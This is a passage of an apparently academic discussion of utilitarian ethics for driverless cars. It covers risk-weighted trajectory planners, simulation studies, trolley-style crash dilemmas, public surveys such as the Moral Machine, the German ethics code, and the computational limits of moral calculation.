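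The survey's weights are hard to transfer to a car. The survey used probabilities such as 20% and 80%, and the worst harm without an exponent. In traffic the probabilities are tiny, so the exponent γ largely determines how much the worst case matters. With the survey's weights, the car in the example takes B if γ is below about 13, C if it is between about 13 and 98, and A if it is higher. Geisslinger chose γ to bring the average maximin cost into the same range as the other costs. This is a sensible technical choice, but no participant voted on it, and it can affect the car's decision more than the percentages they chose.

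### Average risk and total risk

The Bayes cost averages the risks to road users, whereas a utilitarian adds them up. Both methods rank trajectories in the same order when the planner compares them by the Bayes cost alone, because every total is divided by the same number of road users. The choice between averaging and adding does matter when the planner weighs risk against travel time.

At the prices used for the parked cars, a serious injury counts as much as 25,000 hours (90 million seconds) of a passenger's time. Suppose that slowing down takes 5 seconds and reduces each pedestrian's risk of serious injury by 2 in 100 million. For one pedestrian, the reduction is worth 1.8 seconds, so the car should keep its speed. For ten pedestrians, the total reduction is worth 18 seconds, so the car should slow down. A planner that uses the average reduction would keep its speed past all ten, because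 the average is still 2 in 100 million however many pedestrians there are.

Bystanders who are in no danger also distort the average. Suppose slowing down would reduce a single pedestrian's risk by 1 in 10 million, which is worth 9 seconds, so the car slows down. If its sensors also detect nine drivers waiting safely at a red light, the average reduction is only a tenth as large and is worth 0.9 seconds, so the car no longer slows down for the same pedestrian. The maximum acceptable risk prevents the worst results of this kind, but it has no effect on risks below the limit.

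Geisslinger and colleagues divide the total risk by the number of road users so that the weights have the same effect on an empty street and a crowded one. If they used the total instead, the Bayes principle would increasingly outweigh maximin as the number of people grew. A utilitarian would want the Bayes principle to count for more when more people could get hurt.

Another problem is that the planner counts road users rather than people. It gives each vehicle one risk because it usually can't detect how many people are inside. A bus with forty passengers therefore counts as much as a car with only a driver. The designers could improve this by roughly estimating how many people each type of vehicle carries.

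### The discount for breaking the rules

Geisslinger and colleagues assign responsibility on three grounds. The first is breaking traffic rules. The planner works out the area that each person could physically and legally reach by a given time, and if a possible collision lies outside that area, the person is responsible for it. The second is the danger a vehicle brings to the road, so the planner slightly discounts the risk to drivers whatever they do, by an amount that depends on the vehicle's mass. The third is room for manoeuvre, which makes a driver responsible for running into the car in front.

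We can combine the first and last terms of the risk cost into

(*w*₁/*n*) Σ (1 − *r*ᵢ)*R*ᵢ

This is a version of Gips's weighted sum over persons. Somebody with no responsibility has a weight of 1, and a pedestrian with an *r* of 0.6 has a weight of 0.4.

Geisslinger divides the last term by *n* to avoid giving anyone's risk a negative weight. With ten road users, each person's risk contributes a tenth of its value to the average. If the planner subtracted the whole of *r*ᵢ*R*ᵢ, anyone with an *r* above 0.1 would have a negative weight, and the planner would favour trajectories that put them in more danger. Geisslinger points out this problem and also keeps *r* below 1 to prevent it.

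The discount can still change whom the car protects. Suppose something blocks trajectory A, leaving only B and C. The Bayes principle favours C, with a total risk of 20 in 100,000 instead of 25. If the pedestrian is crossing illegally and has an *r* of 0.6, the totals become 14 for C and 13 for B, so the car takes B. This doubles the pedestrian's risk from 10 to 20 in 100,000 and halves the occupant's from 10 to 5. The discount also makes the car less likely to slow down for somebody who is breaking the rules.

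Giving less weight to risks borne by people who break traffic rules departs from counting each person equally, because a broken leg is just as bad for somebody who crossed against the light. Geisslinger and colleagues defend this discount as fair and as a way to encourage responsible behaviour, for example by people who would otherwise exploit a cautious car. A utilitarian could accept the second reason if the discount prevented more injuries than it caused. That would require pedestrians to know about the discount and respond to it, which a four-year-old would not do. The planner also can't tell why someone is in the road, so it can't distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is running for their life, a contrast that Geisslinger and colleagues draw. They leave the size of the discount for each offence to future research.

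### Harm in 2,000 simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues compared three planners in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection that includes recorded traffic and hand-made emergencies. Their ethical planner weighted the Bayes, equality and maximin principles equally. A selfish planner minimised only the risk to the car, and a standard planner ignored risk. The other road users followed fixed paths regardless of what the car did, so the team left out the responsibility principle, which makes little sense if nobody else can avoid a collision.

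Among the 100 highest risk estimates for each planner, the ethical planner exposed the car to about as much risk as the selfish one, and other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to much less. In the simulated accidents, however, the harm to other road users as a whole was similar for the two planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this mismatch between estimated risk and harm to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents.

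Geisslinger later reran the scenarios with the survey's weights, and with each principle on its own. The table gives the total harm across all the simulated accidents, which for the Bayes principle amounts to roughly 15 serious injuries.

| Planner | The car | Pedestrians and cyclists | Other vehicles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes only | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
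| Maximin only | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |
| Survey weights | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
| No risk cost | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |

The Bayes principle caused the least harm overall, as a utilitarian would hope. Equality was best for pedestrians and cyclists, but it greatly increased the harm to the car's occupants. Maximin did almost as badly as ignoring risk altogether, because the planner focused on the worst conceivable collision and neglected the probable ones.

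Compared with the selfish planner, the planner with the survey's weights more than halved the harm to pedestrians and cyclists. Most of this harm moved to the car, which suffered 0.51 more, and to other vehicles, which suffered 1.07 more, so the total fell by only 2%. One severe accident could account for a difference that small. Estimated risk again differed from actual harm. The car's average estimated risk was 49% higher than with the selfish planner, while the harm it suffered was 6% higher. One reason is that the car can hit walls and the edge of the road, which the estimates of collisions with other road users do not cover.

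The maximum acceptable risk made a bigger difference than the choice between selfish and ethical weights. Adding a limit of 1 in 100,000 to the planner with the survey's weights reduced the total harm from 15.21 to 12.00. A stricter limit of 1 in a million raised it to 12.73. Geisslinger suspects that the simulation caused this increase, because traffic in it never brakes and may hit a car that slows down or stops.

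None of these figures measures how often such cars would crash on real roads. Many of the scenarios are emergencies designed to be difficult, and even the winning planners in a 2023 competition solved only about half of their CommonRoad scenarios. Geisslinger found little visible difference between the selfish and the ethical car in most scenarios. In a few, however, the positions that different principles favoured two seconds ahead were more than 10 m apart.

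### Danger as other drivers see it

The Munich planner estimates a separate harm for each party, so a cyclist's injuries count for more than the dent in the car. But it uses one collision probability for both, and leaves out how well the other person can predict the car. Tolksdorf and colleagues are therefore only partly right when they object that the planner considers risk from the car's perspective alone. They are concerned with cases such as a driverless car overtaking through another driver's blind spot and cutting in. Its sensors may show a safe gap, while the other driver is startled by a car they could not see.

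Tolksdorf and colleagues simulated 683 CommonRoad scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 where lanes merge and 65 from a recorded highway. An egoistic planner minimised the risk from the car's perspective, an altruistic planner minimised it from everyone else's, and a collective planner minimised the average of the two. All three were also designed to make progress. Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective planner increased the risk to the car by 7.5 to 8.7% and reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3%, depending on how uncertain those users were about the car's movements.

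The planners drove differently in some scenes. At one T-junction, the egoistic car turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the collective car let it pass first. At a merge, the collective car moved into a narrow gap if the other drivers could predict it well, and otherwise dropped back to a larger one. The altruistic planner had the worst overall results. It exposed its own car to a lot of extra risk without consistently making the others much safer than the collective planner did. A utilitarian would expect this kind of self-sacrifice to do badly, because equal counting includes the people in the car.

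These percentages are estimates of risk, not counts of injuries. The team set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, and those drivers did not react to the car. A real driver taken by surprise might swerve or brake and cause a collision, but in the simulation surprise could only raise the risk estimate. A utilitarian should also count the driver's fear as a small loss of welfare, separate from the chance of injury. The scenes involved merging, turning and highway traffic, so we can learn little from them about pedestrians.

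### A car that learns to limit risk

The planners described so far calculate the cost of each trajectory while driving. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, moved this calculation into training. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Their program practised in a simulator on 1,300 recorded traffic scenes from Waymo's public data. It earned rewards for progress, a steady speed and a smooth ride. Its risk cost combined the Bayes, equality and maximin terms from the Munich planner, without the responsibility discount.

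The training method is designed to maximize reward while keeping the expected total risk cost below a limit. Extra speed can't compensate for exceeding the limit, but because the limit applies to the total over time, safe driving before and after a dangerous moment can offset it. The Munich planner's maximum acceptable risk is stricter in this respect, since it applies to every trajectory.

Li and Okhrin tested the program in 75 scenes that were not in its training. They compared it with a selfish version, which counted only the car's own risk, and a version trained without any penalty for risk.

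| Version | Cost limit | Average risk to the car | Average risk to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| No risk cost | None | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Selfish | 0.6 | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Ethical | 0.6 | 0.029 | 0.071 |
| Selfish | 1.0 | 0.025 | 0.119 |
| Ethical | 1.0 | 0.031 | 0.099 |

Most of the improvement came from taking risk into account at all. Even the selfish version reduced the risk to others by about three quarters at the stricter limit, because a car that avoids collisions to protect itself also protects whoever it would have hit. The ethical version did better, but the results varied so much between scenes that its advantage over the selfish version is uncertain. In one scene, the version without a risk cost tried to squeeze past a cyclist on a two-way road with a line of oncoming traffic, while the ethical version stayed behind the cyclist.

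At the stricter limit, the ethical version was also safer for its own occupants than the selfish one. Li and Okhrin conclude that consideration for others makes the car itself safer. This may be true, but the limit could also explain the result. The selfish version only had to keep its own risk below the limit, and could drive faster as long as it did. The ethical version also counted other people's risks and the worst possible harm toward the same limit, so the limit was tighter for it. At the looser limit, the selfish version was safer for its own occupants.

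The program also had unusually good information about pedestrians. To estimate their risk in training, Li and Okhrin used the paths people had actually taken, with some random error added, instead of predicting them. But the program's input covers only the four nearest pedestrians or cyclists, so at a crowded crossing it could not take a fifth person into account.

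## Crashes that cannot be avoided: counting casualties and its critics

The Munich planner divides small risks among people who will almost certainly be unharmed. Public debate about driverless cars has focused on a much rarer case, in which somebody will die whatever the car does. The usual utilitarian proposal is for the car to choose the action that causes the fewest casualties.

### One passenger or several pedestrians

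When outcomes are uncertain, the rule compares expected deaths, the sum of each person's chance of dying. Lin (2016), in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, imagines a car taking its owner along a cliff road when a school bus comes round the corner, partly in the car's lane. The crash would endanger 30 people: 28 children, the bus driver and the car's owner. If each has a one in three chance of dying, hitting the bus would cause 10 expected deaths, while driving off the cliff would cause one, the owner's. The rule therefore favours driving off the cliff, as it would whenever the average chance of dying in the collision was above 1 in 30. If the other vehicle were a car with five people in it, the threshold would be 1 in 6.

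*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) uses simpler cases, in which every death is certain. Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot* reprints the paper with annotations.

| If the car stays on course | If the car swerves | Fewest casualties |
|---|---|---|
| Several pedestrians die | One passer-by dies | Swerve |
| Several pedestrians die | The car hits an obstacle and its passenger dies | Swerve |
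| One pedestrian dies | The car hits an obstacle and its passenger dies | Tie |

The rule is only a rough version of utilitarianism, because it counts only deaths, not injuries or anything else that affects welfare. In another of Lin's examples, a car must hit either an eight-year-old girl or an 80-year-old woman. Counting casualties gives a tie, but a utilitarian who counts welfare has a reason to save the girl, who probably has far more life ahead of her.

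### Killing and letting die

Many people think that killing is worse than letting die. Suppose an inattentive human driver is about to run over five pedestrians, and the car's crash-avoidance system takes control and swerves, killing one person on the right. Lin points out that the system would merely have let five people die if it had done nothing. Because it intervened, it killed someone, and its manufacturer may be liable. Lin finds both swerving and doing nothing defensible.

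A utilitarian replies that victims die whether they are killed or not rescued, and that five deaths are worse than one. The aversion to killing is useful because people who kill are usually more dangerous than people who fail to rescue. But this reason depends on human motives, which a crash-avoidance system doesn't have.

The objection is also weak when the car is already driving itself, because a car that continues into five pedestrians kills them. In the trolley problem, as the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced it in 1967, the driver of a runaway tram must choose between killing one man and killing five. Foot thought the driver should steer toward the one, since he would be killing in either case. The distinction between killing and letting die matters mainly for systems that override a human.

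Sometimes the two views agree. In another of Lin's cases, a car is waiting while children cross in front of it, and a truck is about to hit it from behind. The car turns right to spare its passenger a whiplash injury, and the truck drives on into the children. Lin compares this to taking away a shield that someone is holding against gunfire. The turn is also wrong on a count of casualties, provided that the car's software predicts where the truck will go next.

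### Using one person to save others

Roff describes two versions of the trolley problem. In Switch, an observer can divert a runaway trolley from five workmen onto a track with one. In Bridge, she can stop it only by pushing a large man off a bridge into its path. Either action kills one person and saves five, but most philosophers accept diverting the trolley, while many people, including most non-philosophers, reject pushing the man.

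A common explanation is that pushing the man uses him as a means, because his body stops the trolley. Diverting the trolley does not use the person on the side track, because it would save the five just as well if that track were empty. Likewise, a car does not use the passer-by it hits when it swerves onto a pavement, or its passenger when it swerves into a wall. To use someone as a means, a car would have to hit them in order to slow itself down, which would be pointless because hitting a pedestrian barely changes the speed of a two-tonne car. So even if it is wrong to push the man in Bridge, people can accept most of what the fewest-casualties rule requires of cars.

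Utilitarians usually respond to Bridge by arguing that in real life pushing someone would probably fail, and that a society in which people did such things would be frightening, so a firm rule against it has good consequences. If we stipulate that pushing will work and that nobody will ever know, a consistent act utilitarian has to accept that pushing is right. Critics think this refutes the theory. Utilitarians tend to reply that our intuitions developed for ordinary situations and are unreliable in such strange ones.

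Lin raises a related worry about targeting, using a case in which a car must hit one of two motorcyclists and only one is wearing a helmet. The rider with the helmet is more likely to survive, so a car that minimizes expected deaths would hit the rider who took more care. A utilitarian can also object to this if it would discourage riders from wearing helmets, but that objection is fairly weak because such crashes would be so rare that a sensible rider would wear one anyway. The remaining objection is that hitting the more careful rider is unfair, which a count of casualties doesn't take into account.

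### The separateness of persons

Rawls objected that utilitarians treat a society as if it were one person. Somebody may sensibly accept a painful operation now for better health later, because the same person suffers the pain and gets the benefit. A passenger who dies when the car swerves into a wall to avoid five pedestrians gets nothing from their survival. Adding up the six lives hides the fact that the harm and the benefit fall on different people.

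But the pedestrians are also separate persons, and each has as much to lose as the passenger. A critic who refuses to count them needs some other way to choose. Tossing a coin would give all six the same chance of surviving, but on average three people would die instead of one.

Utilitarians can also ask which rule the six people would have chosen before knowing which of them would be the passenger. If each was equally likely to be in any of the six positions, each person's chance of dying would be 1 in 6 under the fewest-casualties rule, 1 in 2 if a coin toss decided, and 5 in 6 if the car always protected its passenger. The argument is weaker for someone who commutes by car and rarely walks.

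### The passenger's claim on the car

Lin suggests that owners may reasonably expect their car to owe them "allegiance", unlike a city bus. Consent is also a problem. A driver who steers off the cliff to spare the school bus makes a noble sacrifice, but Lin considers the same act criminal when a machine does it to an owner who never knew this was possible.

A utilitarian answers that owning the car does not make the owner's life more valuable, and that the children did not consent to a collision either. Lin also mentions the opposite argument, that passengers should bear more of the risk because they brought the car onto the street. Manufacturers could largely solve the consent problem by telling buyers beforehand what the car will do.

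Utilitarians defend some loyalties, such as that of parents to their children, because people generally live better with them. Programming a car to kill five strangers to save its passenger seems hard to defend on those grounds. The case for it would be stronger if people refused to use any other kind of driverless car and kept driving themselves, which would lead to more deaths. Whether they would refuse is an empirical question.

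### Approving of a car and buying it

Bonnefon and colleagues surveyed a total of 1,928 people about this in six online surveys in 2015. They recruited US residents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and paid them 25 cents each. The table gives one main result from each survey.

| Participants | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 182 | Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 76% agreed |
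| 451 | Should the car sacrifice its passenger to save one pedestrian? | 23% approved |
| 259 | How likely are you to buy the car, if a family member may be riding with you? (1–100) | Median of 19 for a car that minimises casualties, 50 for one that protects its passengers |
| 267 | How many of 100 points would you give a car that kills its passenger to save ten people? | Median of 50 for morality, 50 for other people's cars, 33 for buying one |
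| 376 | Should the law make cars sacrifice a passenger to save ten people? (0–100) | Average probably between 33 and 46 |
| 393 | How likely are you to buy a driverless car? (0–100) | Median of 21 if the government required such sacrifices, 59 if it did not |

Participants approved of cars that minimise casualties and wanted other people to have them, but preferred to ride in cars that protect their passengers. Few approved of sacrificing one passenger to save one pedestrian, but this is not evidence against utilitarianism, because one person dies either way.

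Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma. Everyone would be safer overall if all cars minimised casualties, but each buyer is tempted to choose one that protects its passengers. A government could require the safer software, but if that put people off driverless cars, the delay in adopting them could lead to more deaths than the requirement prevented. Suppose driverless cars would save 1,000 lives a year and the requirement would save another 10. A one-year delay would lose 1,000 lives, and the requirement would take a century to make up for them. A utilitarian might therefore allow cars that protect their passengers, even while thinking that such a car acts wrongly in the crash.

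This conclusion depends on stated intentions, which are weak evidence of what people will buy. The participants were imagining a product they couldn't yet own, and the median for even the protective car was only 50. The question also assumes private ownership. Someone who hires a robotaxi for ten minutes probably gives little thought to how its software would handle such a crash. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that attitudes might change.

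### The Moral Machine

In *The Moral Machine Experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) used an online game to collect far more answers, recording 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors saw a car whose brakes had failed and chose which of two groups should die. The groups differed in up to nine ways, including their number, age, gender, fitness and social status, and whether they were crossing legally. The team varied several factors at once so that it could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

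Players most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to survive than old ones. Players only weakly preferred to spare pedestrians over passengers.

The preference for saving more people varied between countries and was stronger in individualistic cultures. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) gives country scores from 0, for the weakest preference, to 1, for the strongest. The United States scores 0.68, Mexico 0.53, China 0.21 and Japan 0. Japan's preference was the weakest of the 117 countries ranked, but its score does not mean that Japanese players were indifferent to numbers.

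Awad and colleagues acknowledge two important limits. The players chose to take part, so they do not represent their countries, and every outcome in the game was certain.

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, also objected that players could not ask for equal treatment. They surveyed 2,352 people in the US and UK. When participants had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% chose women. When others could also choose to treat both equally, 97.9% did so. Most also chose equal treatment for age, fitness and social status. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

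In a published reply, Awad and colleagues objected that the word "kill" appeared in the other options but not in the option to treat people equally. They suggested that an option to kill children and elderly people "indiscriminately" would have been less popular. Bigman and Gray had already tried a less flattering wording in a second survey, and 92.6% still wanted cars to ignore gender. But support for equality fell by at least 16 percentage points on half of the questions.

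The reply also reported answers from 585,531 players who used sliders to set the importance of each factor, with equal treatment at the midpoint. They still favoured saving more lives and younger lives, but their most common choice for gender, fitness and social status was equal treatment. Each slider started at a position based on the player's earlier choices, which may have influenced the answer. But the preference for saving more lives appeared under all three methods, so it is much better supported than the preferences about who should live.

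### What a survey can show about right action

Roff observes that asking people about moral dilemmas shows what they think, which may differ from what morality requires. A utilitarian would agree, because a rich person's death would be no worse if most players preferred to save the rich.

Public opinion can still affect a policy's consequences, since outraged people may reject a technology that would have saved lives. Awad and colleagues mostly make this modest claim. They say policymakers should know about the preference for sparing children and prepare for a backlash if they decide not to follow it.

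Some philosophers treat widely shared intuitions as evidence about morality. The preference for saving more lives is more plausible as evidence than choices that change when a survey adds a third option.

Researchers now also use the data to evaluate AI systems. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) presents 10,000 such crashes to each language model, calculates how much each of the nine factors affects its choices, and measures how far the results are from the human average. A model that ignored social status would score worse on this measure, although equal treatment was the most common choice when players had that option.

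### Training a car on human preferences

Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, trained a decision program on people's preferences. They wrote 200 scenarios in which a crash was imminent and kept 40 for testing. The program received each scenario as a list of 40 numbers, such as the car's speed and how many pedestrians were in each direction. It could continue, swerve left or swerve right. The team disabled braking because they assumed it could no longer prevent the crash.

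Two college-level raters with no training in ethics compared pairs of outcomes and said which was more ethical. A reward model learned to predict their answers, and the team used reinforcement learning to train the program to earn high scores from it. The program then chose the casualty-minimising action in 42.5% of the test scenarios. When the team trained the program without human feedback, on a reward it had designed, agreement with the casualty-minimising action peaked at 90.3%.

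Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice over saving more lives, and that the program learned this preference accurately. They also mention people's reluctance to cause harm by acting. Both explanations are possible, but the evidence for them is weak.

Swerving left was the correct answer in 100 of the 200 scenarios, but the program trained on human preferences never chose it. A program that always swerved left would have agreed with the rule half the time. Reluctance to act should have discouraged both swerves, yet the program did swerve right. In a chart of the training run, the team describes the reward model as overfitting to noise in the preferences, so the program may have failed to learn. Counting how often the raters preferred a left swerve would help to show whether it did.

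Self-sacrifice is also an odd explanation, given how the answers were scored. The correct answer was the action that killed the fewest pedestrians. Passengers did not count, though a utilitarian would have counted them too. A car that sacrificed its passenger to save pedestrians would therefore usually have been marked correct.

The two percentages are also hard to compare. The 90.3% is the highest point on a training curve. It cannot be a score on the 40 test scenarios, where 36 correct answers would make 90% and 37 would make 92.5%. As Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge, two raters also cannot represent the public. The experiment does illustrate a real difficulty with training a program to please people, since the program will minimise casualties only if the people rating it want that.

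### The German code and law

In June 2017, a commission appointed by Germany's transport minister published 20 rules for automated driving (Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, 2017). The commission wanted designers to prevent dilemmas, above all through defensive, anticipatory driving. If a crash is unavoidable, the rules give preventing injury to people priority over preventing damage to property or animals.

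However, the commission thought that nobody could program a choice between one human life and another in a way that was beyond ethical question. Under German law, a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, but a court may find that the driver was not to blame. The court makes that judgement afterwards and bases it on the circumstances, so the commission did not think that a programmer could turn it into a general rule. A utilitarian might conclude the opposite, because the programmer has months to think about a decision that the driver must make in a second, and should be able to make it better.

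Rule 9 forbids any distinction by personal features such as age or gender. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, but states that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". One way to reconcile these statements is to distinguish a policy adopted in advance, which can lower everyone's risk before anyone knows who will be in danger, from offsetting, which sacrifices a particular person because others are more numerous. This distinction is hard to draw in software, because a general policy of steering toward the fewest people still selects a particular victim when the car applies it.

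The rule ends by forbidding people who create the risks of traffic to sacrifice people who are not involved. This would protect a passer-by on the pavement even if swerving into them would save several others. It would also forbid a car to kill an uninvolved pedestrian to save its passenger, although counting casualties rates the two outcomes equally.

Parliament put part of the code into law in 2021. The bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), covers cars that drive themselves in approved areas. Their accident-avoidance systems must aim to prevent and reduce harm, and give human life the highest priority. If a car can't avoid endangering one life or another, it may not weigh them by personal characteristics. There is no mention of offsetting in that clause, and the number of people in a group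 is not a personal characteristic, so the clause neither requires a car to save the greater number nor expressly forbids it.

The German constitution may be stricter. Von Ungern-Sternberg (2020), in *Tod durch Algorithmus?*, refers to the principle that nobody may be degraded to a mere means or an interchangeable quantity. On this view, allowing algorithms to decide who lives could be seen as accepting that some lives are worth less than others. A utilitarian would reply that counting each person as one treats them all as equals. That answers the worry about unequal worth but not the one about interchangeability, since the count does treat one life as replaceable by another.

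### Do such dilemmas matter for design?

Roff thinks the trolley problem distracts people from more important questions about driverless cars. The observer at the switch makes one decision and knows exactly what will happen, while a car makes a long series of decisions under uncertainty. Training a car on thousands of simulated dilemmas would not help, because someone would first have to label the right answers. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Clarity for the Automated Vehicle Ethics Debate*, a commentary on the German code, also states that the trolley dilemma does not apply to automated vehicles.

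A calculation supports much of this criticism. Suppose that swerving would certainly kill the passenger, and that continuing would kill five pedestrians with probability *q*. Swerving causes fewer expected deaths only if 5*q* is greater than 1, so *q* must be above 20%. Braking can make sense when the chance of hitting someone is only 1 in 10,000, so a well-designed car will usually have begun to brake long before it has enough evidence to justify killing its passenger. If braking reduces each pedestrian's chance of dying to 10%, continuing causes at most 0.5 expected deaths, and sacrificing the passenger is wrong even if the car is certain to hit the pedestrians.

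Lin replies that braking is not always the best option, because braking hard on a wet road or with a truck close behind can be more dangerous than steering around an obstacle. Handing control to a human does not solve the problem, since a distracted person may need up to 40 seconds to understand the situation and a typical emergency allows one or two seconds. Lin also defends unrealistic examples as a way to isolate one moral question at a time, much as biologists send spiders into space to study how gravity affects their webs.

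Awad and colleagues argue that we need to agree on a rule for unavoidable crashes, however rare they are. Nobody knows how often they happen, because drivers who die cannot report a dilemma and survivors may not have noticed one. With millions of cars on the road, even very unlikely events will happen. A car that always brakes in its lane is also following a rule, and somebody will be responsible for the results.

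This shows that every car will do something in a dilemma, but not that it needs a special program for dilemmas. A planner that compares everyone's risk in ordinary traffic can do the same when every option is bad. A separate program for sacrificing people would add a danger, because if the car falsely detected pedestrians, the program could drive a passenger into a wall to save them.

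## What the calculation leaves out, and why rules are used instead

Even with good sensors and well-chosen weights, a planner compares only some of the actions a car could take, over a few seconds, using estimates that are partly wrong. Critics have argued that these limits would prevent any machine from applying utilitarianism. Many utilitarians accept the limits but conclude only that a car should often follow a rule instead of working out the best action each time.

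### Too many possible futures

A car may brake a little, wait, steer and brake again, and the value of each step depends on what the car does next. Winfield's consequence engine could simulate about 30 candidate actions in each half-second cycle. If a robot could choose among 30 actions at each of ten steps, there would be 30¹⁰, or about 590 trillion, sequences to compare. Simulating them all at the engine's rate would take more than 300,000 years.

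Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, studied how the work of moral evaluation grows with the size of the problem. If a robot could instantly look up the exact value of any outcome, comparing *n* single actions would take only *n* look-ups. But if it can combine actions, it has 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to check, and far more sequences if their order matters. Four actions give 15 combinations and 64 ordered sequences. Twenty give about a million combinations and more than six billion billion sequences. Order matters for a car because braking and then steering may avoid a pedestrian whom it would hit by steering first.

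Real robots also have to predict the outcomes. Cloos planned to use Bayesian networks for this in the Utilibot. Stenseke points out that calculating exact probabilities in such networks, or even approximating them, is intractable in general, meaning that with every known method the computing time grows explosively in the worst case. The calculation is easy for simple networks, such as a chain in which each event depends only on the one before, but these may be too simple to represent the world.

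Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, studied how hard it is to check whether a moral principle permits a finished plan.

| Principle | What a program must check | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | Is any action in the plan wrong in itself? | Polynomial |
| Do no harm | Would leaving out some of the actions have avoided a harm? | co-NP-complete |
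| Utilitarianism | Could any other plan lead to a better final state? | PSPACE-complete |
| Asimov's first law | Could any other plan have prevented one of the harms? | PSPACE-complete |

"Polynomial" means the work grows manageably as the plan gets longer. Here a program only has to read through the plan once. For a co-NP-complete problem, a program can quickly check a proposed counterexample, but no known method always finds one quickly. A ten-step plan, for instance, has 1,024 subsets of actions that could be left out. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard and probably harder.

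Rules are not always easier to apply than utilitarianism. Asimov's law, for example, forbids a robot to allow avoidable harm, so a program must search through all the alternatives, as a utilitarian would. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (2022) found that merely deciding whether a robot's values conflict in a given situation is also PSPACE-complete.

*On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations* (Reynolds, 2005) found consequentialism and deontology equally complex. Stenseke and Balkenius note in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms* that this conflicts with the later result for action plans. Whether the two are equally complex probably depends on how much work each analysis leaves to the program. Lindner and colleagues assume that somebody has already labelled every action as good, bad or neutral, and this labelling is most of the work of deontology.

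These results concern the worst case among all possible problems, so they are weaker objections to a utilitarian car than they may seem. Many of the 590 trillion sequences lead to the same position and speed, and a planner that works backwards from the last step can evaluate each such state once and reuse the answer. With 10,000 states, 30 actions and ten steps, it needs only 3 million evaluations. But the states must also include where other people are. If five pedestrians could each be in any of 100 places, there would be 10 billion times as many states, so planners have to sample or simplify.

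Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, and suggests that consequentialism may be better as an ideal than as a way of making decisions. The argument rules out a guarantee of finding the best action, but a car can find a sequence that avoids the pedestrian without finding the best of 590 trillion. A utilitarian will prefer a car that usually finds a good action to one that doesn't search for one.

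### Effects beyond the next few seconds

A planner that looks ten seconds ahead leaves out whatever happens afterwards. A car might avoid a cyclist by stopping across a tram line and score well because the tram is still 15 seconds away. Designers can partly fix this by scoring the situation at the end of the simulation, with a penalty for stopping in a dangerous place.

The philosopher James Lenman raised a much larger problem in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000). Most of an action's consequences lie in the distant future, and we can't predict them. If the right action is the one with the best consequences overall, it seems we never have any idea which action is right.

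In *Cluelessness*, Greaves illustrates this with someone who helps an old lady across the road. Doing so delays other people by a few seconds, and some of them will conceive a child that day. The delay probably changes which sperm fertilises the egg, and so which child is born. That child's actions will affect others for centuries, and may easily matter more than the help did. A car that waits at a crossing has the same kind of effects.

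An action's distant effects can remain large. If a different child is born because of the action, that child's whole life is one of its effects, and the number of people affected grows over time. We also can't expect the good and bad effects to cancel out. If each effect is equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the total is on average about 8 units away from zero after 100 effects, and about 80 after 10,000.

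Greaves's answer is to use expected consequences instead of actual ones. We can imagine that braking for a pedestrian will somehow lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but we can just as easily imagine that not braking will. With no evidence either way, we should give the two stories equal probability. They then cancel exactly in the expected utility, even though the actual effects will not.

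Lenman had objected that this relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when we have no evidence to favour any of them. The principle leads to contradictions if it is applied without restriction. If all we know about a book is that its cover has a single colour, the chance that it is red could be one half if the options are red and not red, or one in ten if we list ten colours. Greaves replies that this refutes only the unrestricted principle, and that medical statistics relies on similar reasoning. Her reply seems right, at least for stories that mirror each other as closely as the two about the dictator.

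In the harder cases, which Greaves calls complex cluelessness, we have real but conflicting reasons to expect the long-term effects to be good or bad. Greaves's example is a charity that prevents children from dying of malaria. Saving children probably affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. The same arguments apply to a car that saves a child by braking.

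Greaves explores an approach that uses a range of probabilities instead of a single one, and permits an action unless some alternative has a higher expected value throughout the range. If the effects of population growth are uncertain enough, this rule would permit a utilitarian car to run the child over. That result is surely a better reason to reject the rule than to let the car hit the child. A utilitarian can also reply that saving the child has an obvious benefit, which vague worries about population do not outweigh until someone shows that the long-term effects are probably bad.

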